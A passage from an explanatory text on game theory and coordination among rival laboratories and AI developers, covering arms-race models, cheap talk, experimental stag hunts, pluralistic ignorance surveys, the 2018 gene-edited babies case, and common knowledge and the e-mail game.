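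Uncertainty about where the danger begins can cause a different problem. For example, ten laboratories might each be able to run up to ten risky experiments. Each experiment adds 0.2 to the payoff of the laboratory that runs it, and a disaster would subtract 5 from every laboratory's payoff. If everyone knows that the 51st experiment across all the laboratories would cause the disaster, they can agree to run five each. A laboratory that trusts the others to run five then does best by stopping at five itself, since a sixth would add 0.2 to its payoff but cause the disaster, which subtracts 5.

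If the disaster is instead equally likely to come at any of the 100 experiments, each one adds 1 percentage point to the risk. The laboratory running it takes on an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than the 0.2 it gains, so it runs all ten of its experiments whatever the others do. Every laboratory reasons the same way, so the disaster is certain and each ends up with −3. No amount of confidence in the others would help, because the uncertainty has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Research that narrowed the danger point to somewhere between the 51st and 70th experiments would restore the assurance game. The 51st would then add 5 percentage points to the risk, and the expected loss of 0.25 to the laboratory running it would exceed its gain of 0.2.

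### How a few committed racers can start an arms race

Actors also differ in how much they want to go ahead, and they usually keep this to themselves. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two states that each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that stays unarmed while the other builds loses d. Building costs c, and a state that builds alone gains a small advantage, μ.

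The cost c includes political and moral costs as well as money. Each state knows its own cost but not the other's, and the two costs are independent. A state whose cost is below μ builds whatever the other does, so it is a committed racer. Any other state would rather that neither built, but would build if it were sure that the other was going to. If q is now the probability that the other state builds, a state builds when

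c ≤ (1 − q)μ + qd

Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. Then 5 per cent of possible states are committed racers. If a state faces a 5 per cent chance that its rival will build, it will build when its own cost is below 0.88, which is true of 11 per cent of possible states. But if the chance is 11 per cent, it will build when its cost is below 1.46, which is true of 18 per cent. Repeating the calculation raises the share that build to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. Both states therefore build for certain, although there is a 90 per cent chance that neither is a committed racer.

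How far the fear spreads in this example depends on how many states lie just beyond the committed racers, ready to build at a slight risk. The number of committed racers hardly matters. If μ were 0.04, only one state in 200 would be committed, and the fear would still spread to everyone. Baliga and Sjöström call the exact requirement the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the proportion of possible states with costs below c, the condition is that F(c) × d is at least c at every cost level. When this holds, a state that expects every lower-cost state to build will always want to build too.

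If almost all the uncommitted states had costs between 4 and 8, the spread would stop at once, because a 5 per cent chance of facing a committed racer makes building worthwhile only for states with costs below 0.88. Whether a few reckless laboratories will set off a race therefore depends on how close the moderate ones are to joining in.

The fear also spreads only if both states' costs are in doubt. If everyone knows that one state's cost is at least 0.88, there is an equilibrium in which that state stays unarmed, and so does the other unless it is a committed racer. In the example, 89 per cent of possible states have costs that high. A laboratory that can convince everyone of its preferences may therefore be able to stop a race without first learning its rival's preferences.

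The spiral also depends on fear making an actor more aggressive. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that this happens when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Under other conditions, an actor that expects aggression becomes less aggressive. Two AI developers who thought a race would probably be fatal might therefore slow down when they learned of each other's progress, but they would have to believe this before the race began.

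### How talk can stop the spread

Suppose that the two states can each send a message before deciding whether to arm, and that the messages are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs. Such messages seem useless, because each state wants the other to stay unarmed whatever it plans to do itself, and so has a reason to sound peaceful. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this objection about stag hunts. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious arrangement, in which aggressive states send a hawkish message and peaceful ones a dovish message, always leads to an arms race when the multiplier condition holds.

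They find a less obvious arrangement that works. The states with the lowest building costs, including all the committed racers, say "Dove". States with high costs, which are the large majority when committed racers are very rare, also say "Dove". Only states with costs in between say "Hawk". If both states say "Hawk", neither builds, because each has shown that it is not a committed racer. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", high-cost states stay unarmed and low-cost states build.

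No state gains by changing its message. Low-cost states plan to build anyway and say Dove because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. High-cost states say Dove because saying Hawk would lead them into more arms races. States with intermediate costs care most about matching the other side. By saying Hawk, they give up some chance of peace but are never unarmed against an armed rival.

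Fear stops spreading because the states in between do not say Dove. In the example with 5 per cent committed racers, a high-cost state that hears Dove has a 77 per cent chance of facing another high-cost state, which is enough for it to stay unarmed. The table below applies the equations to the same example with different proportions of committed racers. Without messages, both states build for certain in every row. Percentages are rounded.

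| Committed racers | Neither builds | One builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 44 per cent | 24 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 73 per cent | 19 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 0.05 per cent | 90 per cent | 8 per cent | 2 per cent |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race falls towards zero as committed racers become rarer, but in this example the chance is low only if they are very rare. If one state in 20 is a committed racer, talk prevents an arms build-up less than half the time, and in almost a quarter of cases a state that held back finds that its rival did not. They also show that some betrayal of this kind is unavoidable, because a committed racer would reveal itself only if doing so made its rival less likely to build, and in fact it would make the rival more likely to build. Every type of state still expects to do better with talk,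 because without it an arms race is certain.

Talk can also fail under the same assumptions. There is always an equilibrium in which each state ignores what the other says, and another in which talk has an effect but leads to peace only about half the time, even when committed racers are extremely rare. The model does not show how states would settle on the best equilibrium. Talk also has no effect on the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma.

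Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the different strategies with historical cases. In 1913 Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday". Baliga and Sjöström regard this as a sincere peaceful offer, to which Germany responded aggressively. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to keep the treaty. They think the Soviet Union and the United States may both have been sincere when they signed the 1963 test ban treaty. Ronald Reagan was openly hostile to the Soviet Union and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases show that states have used such strategies, but they are too few and too open to other explanations to test the model.

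### What people do in experiments

If risk dominance decided the outcome, people would hold back whenever their threshold was below 50 per cent and proceed whenever it was above. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental support for the global-games approach as strong. The evidence from simple stag hunts is more mixed. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, 2020) combined data from eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects, who could not communicate and did not keep the same partner throughout. By the eighth round, the proportion choosing the cooperative option ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across games with thresholds between 50 and 90 per cent.

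They then ran their own experiment with undergraduates at Brown University. In each of 15 rounds, subjects played 16 stag hunts at once with a new partner. The table gives results for six of the games, from sessions with 70 subjects. In the table, "restraint" means the cooperative choice.

| Confidence threshold | Restraint in round 1 | Restraint in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 per cent | 84 per cent | 97 per cent |
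| 40 per cent | 74 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 47 per cent | 59 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 55 per cent | 56 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 67 per cent | 44 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 91 per cent | 40 per cent | 9 per cent |

In the game with the same threshold as the running example, 67 per cent, nearly half the subjects cooperated at first, but only one in ten did in the last round. In the game with a threshold of 47 per cent, cooperation was risk dominant, but only 40 per cent of subjects chose it in the last round. In another game, with a threshold of 80 per cent, half the subjects were still cooperating at the end. The size of the threshold therefore affects behaviour, but whether it is above or below 50 per cent does not determine whether subjects will cooperate.

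Groups playing the same game could also reach very different levels of cooperation. In one game with a threshold of 43 per cent, cooperation rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another. Early experience within a group can apparently matter as much as the payoffs, which is a reason to take particular care over the first few months of an agreement.

Dal Bó and colleagues looked for other explanations. Paying subjects in lottery tickets, a method designed to remove the effect of attitudes to risk, made no consistent difference. But cooperation was considerably higher when subjects saw one game at a time than when the same game appeared among 16, and in a game with a threshold of 62 per cent it reached high levels and could grow with experience. The earlier studies also found more cooperation at one threshold, 80 per cent, when subjects were likely to meet the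 same partner more often. This is encouraging for fields where a few laboratories deal with each other for years.

Larger groups have done worse in a related game, the minimum-effort game. Each member pays for the level of effort they choose, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest level chosen. The game resembles a safety agreement that one careless laboratory can ruin. Dal Bó and colleagues report that in experiments beginning with Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), subjects tended strongly and quickly to settle on the lowest effort, although everyone would have earned more if all had chosen the highest. Carlsson and Ganslandt (1998), in *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, found that adding a little noise to such games singles out one outcome, which agrees with the 1990 results.

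The even-odds reasoning from global games suggests why group size matters here. Suppose a member gives up 1 to make an extra unit of effort and receives 3 if everyone else matches it. In a pair, a member at the cutoff puts the chance of that at one half, so she expects to receive 1.5 and makes the effort. In a group of four, she puts it at one quarter, so she expects to receive 0.75 and does not.

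How far these results apply to laboratories, companies and governments is uncertain. The Brown subjects earned about $34 on average, and in the game with the running example's threshold the difference between the best and worst results was $28. In theory the size of the stakes does not affect the threshold, but a minister who could leave a country exposed has far more to lose by trusting than a student with a few dollars at stake. Organisations also have advisers, rivals whose record they know, and ways to talk and inspect, all of which could raise cooperation above the levels in the experiments. But a director has to guess at payoffs that the students could read on a screen. The general pattern, that people cooperate less as the threshold rises, is more likely to apply to these organisations than any of the percentages.

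## Finding out what the actors privately think

Rosa can work out her confidence threshold from her own payoffs, but to know whether she has reached it, she must also estimate what Karl wants. People often misjudge what others want. Sometimes most members of a group hold a view while wrongly believing that most of the others do not, which is called pluralistic ignorance.

In well-known surveys published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were, whereas the two averages would have been about the same if they had judged one another correctly. The summary also links this misperception to less action and greater alienation.

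One reason actors misjudge each other's views is that people hide them. In public, people may say what is socially acceptable rather than what they privately want, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) mentions the late Soviet Union, where many people opposed the regime but believed that others supported it. Similarly, if a laboratory director keeps quiet about her doubts about publishing to avoid looking timid, every other director has a reason to think she wants to publish.

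Pluralistic ignorance can also arise without anyone lying, if people don't discuss the subject. Bursztyn and colleagues asked Saudi men how often they talked with male friends and relatives about whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Men who often discussed it misjudged other men's views only slightly, while men who rarely discussed it were badly wrong.

### How one person can decide whether ten speak

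Suppose ten scientists learn that a colleague is planning a dangerous experiment. All ten privately think it is wrong, but each will object in public only after a certain number of the others have. Granovetter (1978) called this number a person's threshold and used it to explain why some crowds riot and others do not. Unlike the confidence threshold, which is a probability, it is a count of people who have already acted.

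| Thresholds of the ten scientists | How many object |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |

In the top row, the scientist whose threshold is 0 objects without waiting for anyone. That prompts the scientist with a threshold of 1 to object, their two objections prompt the next, and so on until all ten have objected. In the middle row, one scientist needs two objections instead of one, so the first objector stays alone and may look like a crank. In the bottom row, the scientist who would have started now waits for somebody else, so nobody objects.

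The average threshold is 4.5 in the top row and 4.6 in the other two. An anonymous survey would find ten objectors in each group, but an outsider who saw only the public reaction would think the groups disagreed completely about the experiment.

Real people are less predictable than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to these small differences between groups. In the bottom row, a single unplanned objection from any of the ten would set off all the others. If each scientist has a 5 per cent chance of objecting on impulse at any meeting, the chance that somebody does so is 40 per cent at the first meeting and 92 per cent over five meetings. A group that has years to discuss a danger is therefore less likely to stay silent by accident than one that has a single chance to object.

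The silence also depends on the scientists not knowing one another's thresholds. In each of the three groups, all ten members, even the most cautious, would be willing to object together.

### How to measure the gap

An investigator can look for pluralistic ignorance by asking each member of a group to state their own view anonymously and to guess how many members gave a particular answer. The investigator offers a reward for the most accurate guess, since otherwise people have little reason to think carefully and may use the guess to express approval or disapproval of their colleagues. Comparing the guesses with the real total shows how far people misjudge one another, and in which direction.

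The wording of the question about people's own views matters because a director who agrees that a result is dangerous may still intend to publish it. The investigator should ask whether she would hold back if she were sure that all the others would too, and if so, how sure she would need to be.

Anonymity is hard to provide in a small group. If Rosa and Karl are the only two respondents, each can work out the other's answer from the total. With six laboratories, a unanimous result reveals everyone's answer. Directors can foresee this, so some may give the answer they would be willing to give in public.

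### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

Bursztyn and colleagues used this method in 2017 with 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35. The men attended sessions of about 30 people from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. They answered on their phones, seated so that neighbours could not see their screens. The researchers asked whether women should be allowed to work outside the home and how many others in the room would agree, and offered a $20 gift card for the closest guess.

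The real figure was 87 per cent, but the average guess was 63 per cent. If these figures described how many directors would hold back in the running example, the average guess would fall below the confidence threshold of 67 per cent. A director who believed that guess would publish, while one who knew the real figure would hold back.

The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the real results for their session. Every man had to choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask about their wives' work and got usable answers from 76 per cent.

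| Outcome | Men not shown the results | Men shown the results |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the service | 23.5 per cent | 32.0 per cent |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8 per cent | 16.2 per cent |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1.1 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4 per cent | 9.4 per cent |

The difference in actual employment was too small to rule out chance. The other differences were statistically significant, though the later ones rely on husbands' reports. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between working from home and a better-paid job outside it. Telling them that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working raised the share choosing the outside job from 18 to about 33 per cent.

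*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirmed that students underestimated support for women's work, but it found markedly different patterns on questions about the effects on the family. An investigator therefore can't assume that people who misjudge their colleagues' views on a general principle also misjudge their views on a particular application of it.

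The Saudi men also had an easier decision than Rosa. A man who wants his wife to work mainly needs to know that his neighbours won't disapprove. Rosa needs Karl to act, and his decision depends on what he thinks she will do.

### Willingness to act on climate change

Cutting emissions is closer to joint restraint, because each person's sacrifice achieves little unless others make it too. In its 2021 and 2022 World Poll, Gallup asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and to guess how many out of 100 people in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give the money, but the average guess was 43 per cent. The average guess was too low in every country, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one.

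For each extra percentage point in their guess about others, people were 0.46 percentage points more likely to contribute themselves. If the guess caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people's own willingness may partly cause their guess, because people tend to overestimate how common their own view is. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) calls this the false consensus effect and distinguishes it from pluralistic ignorance. The Saudi experiment is better evidence that correcting beliefs changes behaviour, because the researchers randomly chose who saw the real figures.

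### What AI researchers believe about one another

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues put both kinds of question to researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They used the answers of 327 people who had recently published in the field, about 5 per cent of those eligible. Respondents chose one of five 20-point bands for each guess, and the study used its midpoint.

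| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in the field | 17 per cent | 47 per cent |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82 per cent | 53 per cent |
| The field concentrates too much on standard tests of performance | 88 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Ethical considerations can conflict with scientific progress | 74 per cent | 59 per cent |
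| It is unethical to build and release a system that people can easily use for harm | 59 per cent | 57 per cent |

Researchers badly misjudged one another's views on several questions, but not on the question most closely related to restraint. A campaign to reveal a hidden majority against releasing dangerous systems would therefore have told them little they didn't already know.

An average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are far off. When asked whether governments should regulate the field, 41 per cent of respondents agreed and the average guess was about right, but 31 per cent guessed that no more than a fifth would agree. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were off by an average of 21 points, slightly more than the others. Michael and colleagues gave $10 to charity for each completed survey but did not reward accurate guesses, so some of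 the errors may reflect a lack of effort.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked similar questions of about 125 people who work on making AI systems behave as intended. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that colleagues would see safety research and work on more capable systems as incompatible. However, they accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues found promising. Nearly all respondents came to the survey through a post on one internet forum, and opinions on timing may have changed a great deal since 2024.

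Mistakes about when others expect a decisive finish could make a race more likely. An actor who thinks the others expect one within five years has more reason to fear that they will refuse to wait.

Experts can also estimate one another's views accurately. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), specialists in AI research and policy estimated how widely the public would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one existed. They also predicted their peers' median estimate as 53.9 per cent, close to the actual median of 57.5 per cent. An organiser who wants AI developers to hold back should therefore measure what developers believe about each other instead of assuming that those beliefs are too pessimistic. The 2022 survey had no question about whether researchers would hold back if their rivals did.

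### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the world learned that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited. Such changes can pass to later generations, and many scientists thought the technique was far too immature to use. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) reported that about 60 people outside the study had known or suspected what was happening, according to a list by Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist.

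Several people objected privately to He Jiankui's experiment. William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford University, tried to talk him out of it. Stephen Quake, in whose Stanford laboratory He Jiankui had worked, said that he advised against the experiment and later urged him to get proper ethical approval. Bill Efcavitch, an adviser to He Jiankui's company, asked him why he would risk his career, and secretly hoped that the experiment would fail.

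When Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate and adviser to the company, was told of a pregnancy, he replied that the experiment was endangering the child's health. He added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Mello nevertheless remained an adviser, according to Newser's summary of e-mails obtained by the Associated Press.

The silence resembles the bottom row of the table of thresholds, but pluralistic ignorance may not have caused it. Nobody had asked the 60 what they thought the others believed. Science describes separate conversations and e-mails, so an objector may not have known how many others objected. But some confidants were not opposed. Steve Lombardi, a former biotechnology executive, thought the technique too crude to be safe, yet he approached investors about a related business. The principle was also less firm than the later outcry suggested, since a committee of the US National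 Academies had concluded in 2017 that trials of this kind "might be permitted" under strict criteria.

Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plan defended their silence partly by saying they had been uncertain of his intentions. Knowing their colleagues' views would not have removed that uncertainty. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, propose a place to report such experiments. This could help even when scientists don't know what their colleagues think, because they could raise a concern without starting a public protest.

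### When the answers mislead

He Jiankui said at a small meeting in California in January 2017 that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied for ethical approval for his trial. A survey at that meeting might have counted him as a supporter of restraint.

Researchers have ways to check whether people are merely giving an acceptable answer. In their national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men a list of policies and other men the same list with women working outside the home added. They asked each man only how many items he supported, so no individual revealed his view. The average was 0.8 higher for the longer list, which gives an estimate that 80 per cent of men supported women working outside the home. That is close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

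Researchers can also compare people's answers with their conduct, and Drilled, a climate news outlet, says they routinely do. In an American sample, people who said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming donated 43 per cent more to a climate charity when they had real money to give.

Hiding individual answers removes the embarrassment of answering truthfully but not the strategic reasons to lie. If her rival will see the survey results, a director who could win the large grant by publishing alone has a reason to claim that she supports restraint, even if nobody can trace the answer to her. The Saudi men had no comparable reason to mislead their neighbours. An investigator who surveys rival laboratories should also check the answers against the laboratories' budgets and past conduct.

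Even sincere answers can mislead if they come from people who don't make the decisions. Suppose that 90 per cent of the staff at ten laboratories want to hold back, but all ten directors are among the other 10 per cent. A survey would suggest strong support for restraint, but every laboratory would publish. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 82 per cent of academics but only 58 per cent of people in industry thought that private firms had too much influence. Academics made up 73 per cent of respondents, so the overall figure mostly reflected their views. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the organisers of another survey of AI researchers, who wrote that the range of opinion was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". An investigator should therefore report separately the views of those who can authorise the work, even if they are few.

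Correcting beliefs can also weaken restraint when people have been too optimistic. If Rosa thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that Karl will hold back, that is above her threshold, so she holds back too. If a survey convinces her that the chance is only 60 per cent, she publishes.

The Saudi experiment gives only weak evidence of this effect. Among the 126 men who had overestimated support for women's work, 30.9 per cent of those who did not see the real figures signed their wives up, against 28.2 per cent of those who did. That difference could easily be due to chance. Among the other 374 men, nearly all of whom had underestimated support, the rates were 21.4 and 33.5 per cent respectively.

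An organiser should compare the results with the directors' confidence thresholds before releasing them. Suppose 59 per cent of directors would hold back, their guesses of that figure vary widely, and all of them need 67 per cent confidence that others will hold back. Releasing the result would leave the pessimists below the threshold and lower the optimists' confidence below it too, so it could only reduce restraint. Keeping the result secret may not help for long, since directors who know about the survey will wonder why nobody has published it.

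## What has to be known, and by whom

If an organiser sends reassuring survey results to each director separately, the directors have at most mutual knowledge of them, as when the journal editor spoke privately to Rosa and Karl. How much more they need to know about what the others know depends on how confident each has to be and how the results reached them.

### The formal definition

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines common knowledge in layers. Let E(x) mean that everyone in the group knows x. Then E²(x) means that everyone knows that everyone knows x, E³(x) adds another layer, and so on. Mutual knowledge requires only E(x), while common knowledge requires every statement in the series.

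The philosopher David Lewis coined the term "common knowledge" in 1969. In 1976 Robert Aumann gave economists a version that replaces the endless list with a set of possible states. Suppose Rosa's laboratory tests whether a result is dangerous. If it is, she writes to Karl, and he replies if her letter reaches him. Either letter may get lost. There are four possible states, and the table shows which ones each director would consider possible in each case.

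| State | What has happened | Possible for Rosa | Possible for Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is no danger and Rosa does not write | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | The danger is real but her letter goes astray | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Her letter arrives but his reply goes astray | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | Both letters arrive | 4 | 3, 4 |

In state 4 both directors know that the danger is real, but Karl doesn't know whether his reply arrived, so he has to allow for state 3. In state 3 Rosa would have to allow for state 2, and in state 2 Karl would have to allow for state 1, where there is no danger. State 1 is three steps from state 4, so E and E² are true in state 4 but E³ is not. On Aumann's definition, a fact is common knowledge in a state if it is true in every state that such steps can reach, so the danger is not common knowledge in state 4. If Rosa acknowledged Karl's reply and her acknowledgement arrived,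 state 1 would be four steps away instead of three, and the danger would still not be common knowledge.

### Why a public event is enough

If Rosa instead announces the danger at a meeting with Karl in the room, neither can mistake that situation for any other. No chain leads from it to a state without danger, so the danger becomes common knowledge at once. Lewis explained how people with finite minds can reach common knowledge. Everyone at the meeting has reason to believe that the announcement took place, that everyone else has reason to believe so too, and that the danger is real. If they also trust one another to draw the obvious conclusions, every further level follows without anyone having to work through the levels one by one.

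The political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public rituals work the same way, because people who attend a ceremony also see one another attending. *Beyond unison*, a 2026 paper on people making music together, gives the example of a circle, where everyone can see that they are all visible to one another.

A public statement can be useful even if it contains nothing new. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with an old puzzle. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that she is. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each realises that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes the first time. Without the announcement, they could never have worked out that they were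 muddy, however often he asked. Telling each child privately, without the other noticing, would not have helped.

A group can also have common knowledge without meeting. Halpern and Moses give the example of licensed drivers, who all know what a red light means and know that other drivers do. A safety rule that everyone in a field learns in training could become common knowledge in this way, but a newly discovered danger could not.

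### The coordinated attack problem

The children need only a fixed number of levels, which depends on how many of them are muddy, but some tasks need every level. In a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will too.

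General A sends General B a message proposing that they attack at dawn. A can't rely on the plan until he hears that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B knows that A is waiting for the acknowledgement, so B can't attack until he hears that A received it, and so on.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. If some plan worked, there would be a smallest number of delivered messages with which it could work. That number would be at least one, because without a message B wouldn't know of the plan. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The plan would therefore work with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

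Halpern and Moses proved a more general result. If the generals can attack only together, the attack must be common knowledge between them when it happens. And if message delivery is not guaranteed, as *Common knowledge revisited* summarises it, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge anyway.

Taken literally, this rules out any guaranteed agreement by post. But the generals insist on certainty, whereas a director in the running example will hold back if she is 67 per cent sure that her rival will too, so one might expect a few confirmations to be enough for her.

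### The e-mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that this expectation can be wrong. In a version of the game for two laboratories, Rosa's laboratory tests whether a danger is real, and both directors initially think the danger is as likely to be real as not. If it is not real, a director who holds back loses 2 points whatever her rival does. If it is real, the payoffs are those of the assurance game in the running example.

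If the test finds a danger, Rosa's computer automatically sends Karl's a message. His computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability, e, of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each director then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to publish.

If Rosa's computer has sent nothing, there is no danger and she publishes. If Karl has received nothing, either there is no danger, or there is one and Rosa's first message got lost. If e is 1 per cent, he is 99 per cent sure that there is no danger, so he publishes too.

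Next, suppose Rosa's computer has sent one message and received no reply. She knows that the danger is real. Either her message got lost, which had probability e, or it arrived and Karl's confirmation got lost, which had probability (1 − e) × e. The probability that her own message got lost is therefore

e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1 / (2 − e)

This probability is always more than one half. It is 53 per cent if e is 10 per cent, and 50.3 per cent if e is 1 per cent. If her message got lost, Karl has received nothing and will publish. She is less than 50 per cent sure that he will hold back, well below her threshold of 67 per cent, so she publishes.

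Suppose Karl's computer has received one message, sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. By the same calculation, he thinks it more likely than not that his confirmation got lost. If it did, Rosa has had no reply and, as just shown, she publishes, so Karl publishes too. The same reasoning applies to Rosa after two messages, to Karl after two, and so on, so both directors publish however many messages arrive.

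More reliable e-mail doesn't help. With a loss rate of 1 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least the first ten messages arrive. Both directors then know that the danger is real, each knows that the other knows, and so on for several more levels. They still publish, although both would have preferred that neither publish.

As in the global games that model slightly different readings of a danger, joint restraint fails first in a situation where somebody certainly publishes, and the failure spreads from there. Whether it fails also depends on the threshold. If joint restraint were worth 6 instead of 4, the threshold would be 40 per cent. Rosa could then hold back after an unanswered message, because the chance that Karl received it is almost 50 per cent. Joint restraint would again be an equilibrium.

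### Why one message can work better than many

If the laboratories abolish the confirmations, Rosa sends a single message and both directors know that no reply will follow. With a loss rate of 1 per cent, she is 99 per cent sure that Karl has received it. If he has, he knows that she sent it. If each expects the other to act on the message, both do best by holding back. The only drawback is that once in a hundred times the message gets lost and Rosa holds back alone.

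The confirmations cause the problem because a director who expects one becomes suspicious when it doesn't come. The exchange always ends with one director waiting, and the other has to take that director's doubt into account.

Common p-belief, a concept Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989, helps to explain the difference. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on without end. This keeps all the levels of common knowledge but requires less certainty at each one. *Beyond unison* describes their finding that when p is close to 1, common p-belief supports approximately the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge.

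When Rosa's single message arrives, the danger becomes common 99 per cent belief. In the e-mail game it never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many messages arrive. After many messages, the first few levels of belief are certain or nearly so, but somewhere down the chain a director thinks that his or her last message probably got lost.

In the running example, the two directors need common p-belief with p of at least 2/3. Each can then expect the other to hold back with enough confidence to hold back as well, and joint restraint is an equilibrium. Joint publication remains an equilibrium too.

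A third party can create this level of belief without confirmations. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, given their payoffs. Suppose a journal editor writes to Rosa and Karl, telling each that he is writing to the other, and each letter has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. A director who gets the letter is 90 per cent sure that the other has it, so both can hold back. With six laboratories, each letter's chance of getting lost would have to be below about 8 per cent, because a director needs to be 92 per cent sure that each rival has the letter.

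### People who stop reasoning early

Few people would follow the argument of the e-mail game to the end. Suppose the most trusting kind of director holds back as soon as he hears of the danger. A director who thinks one step ahead expects her rival to be this trusting, but she worries that her first message got lost, so she holds back only once a reply arrives. A director who thinks two steps ahead expects a rival who thinks one step ahead, and so on. Each extra step makes a director want about one more message, so one who thinks four steps ahead holds back after about five.

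Directors who reason less can therefore do better, as long as they expect each other to stop early. But if Rosa is satisfied after two messages and Karl wants six, she may hold back while he publishes.

### Agreement without a shared moment

Even if every message arrives, uncertainty about when it arrives can prevent common knowledge in the strict sense. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) give an example in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, adapted here to a letter. Suppose Rosa's letter always reaches Karl in either one or two days, but he doesn't know when she posted it. After two days, she knows that he has it. But he may have received it only that day, and for all he knows, she posted it the day before and can't yet tell whether it has arrived. So she can't be sure he knows that she knows he has it. A day later she can be sure of that, but not that he knows she is. Each further level of knowledge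 takes more time, so they never reach all the levels that common knowledge requires.

This happens because a fact becomes common knowledge in the usual sense only if everyone learns at the same instant that it is common knowledge. Hardly anything in real life meets that condition. Gonczarowski and Moses point out that people in a video meeting with small delays would never have common knowledge of anything new said in it, which seems absurd.

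They therefore propose a definition that ties each person's knowledge to an event in that person's own experience. Rosa, as she posts the letter, knows that Karl, as he reads it, will know that she, as she posted it, knew, and so on. They illustrate this with a carrier pigeon that takes seven or eight hours but always arrives. The sender and the receiver have common knowledge of the note in this new sense, although they are never in the same place and learn of it hours apart. This requires that if either event happens, the other does too, sooner or later.

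In one version of the generals' problem, one general learns around noon that conditions will suit an attack at sundown. She sends an emissary, who is certain to reach the other general within two hours, and each general needs an hour to prepare. Under the usual definition, they would not have common knowledge before sundown. Yet the first general can safely start preparing when she sends the emissary, and the second when the emissary arrives.

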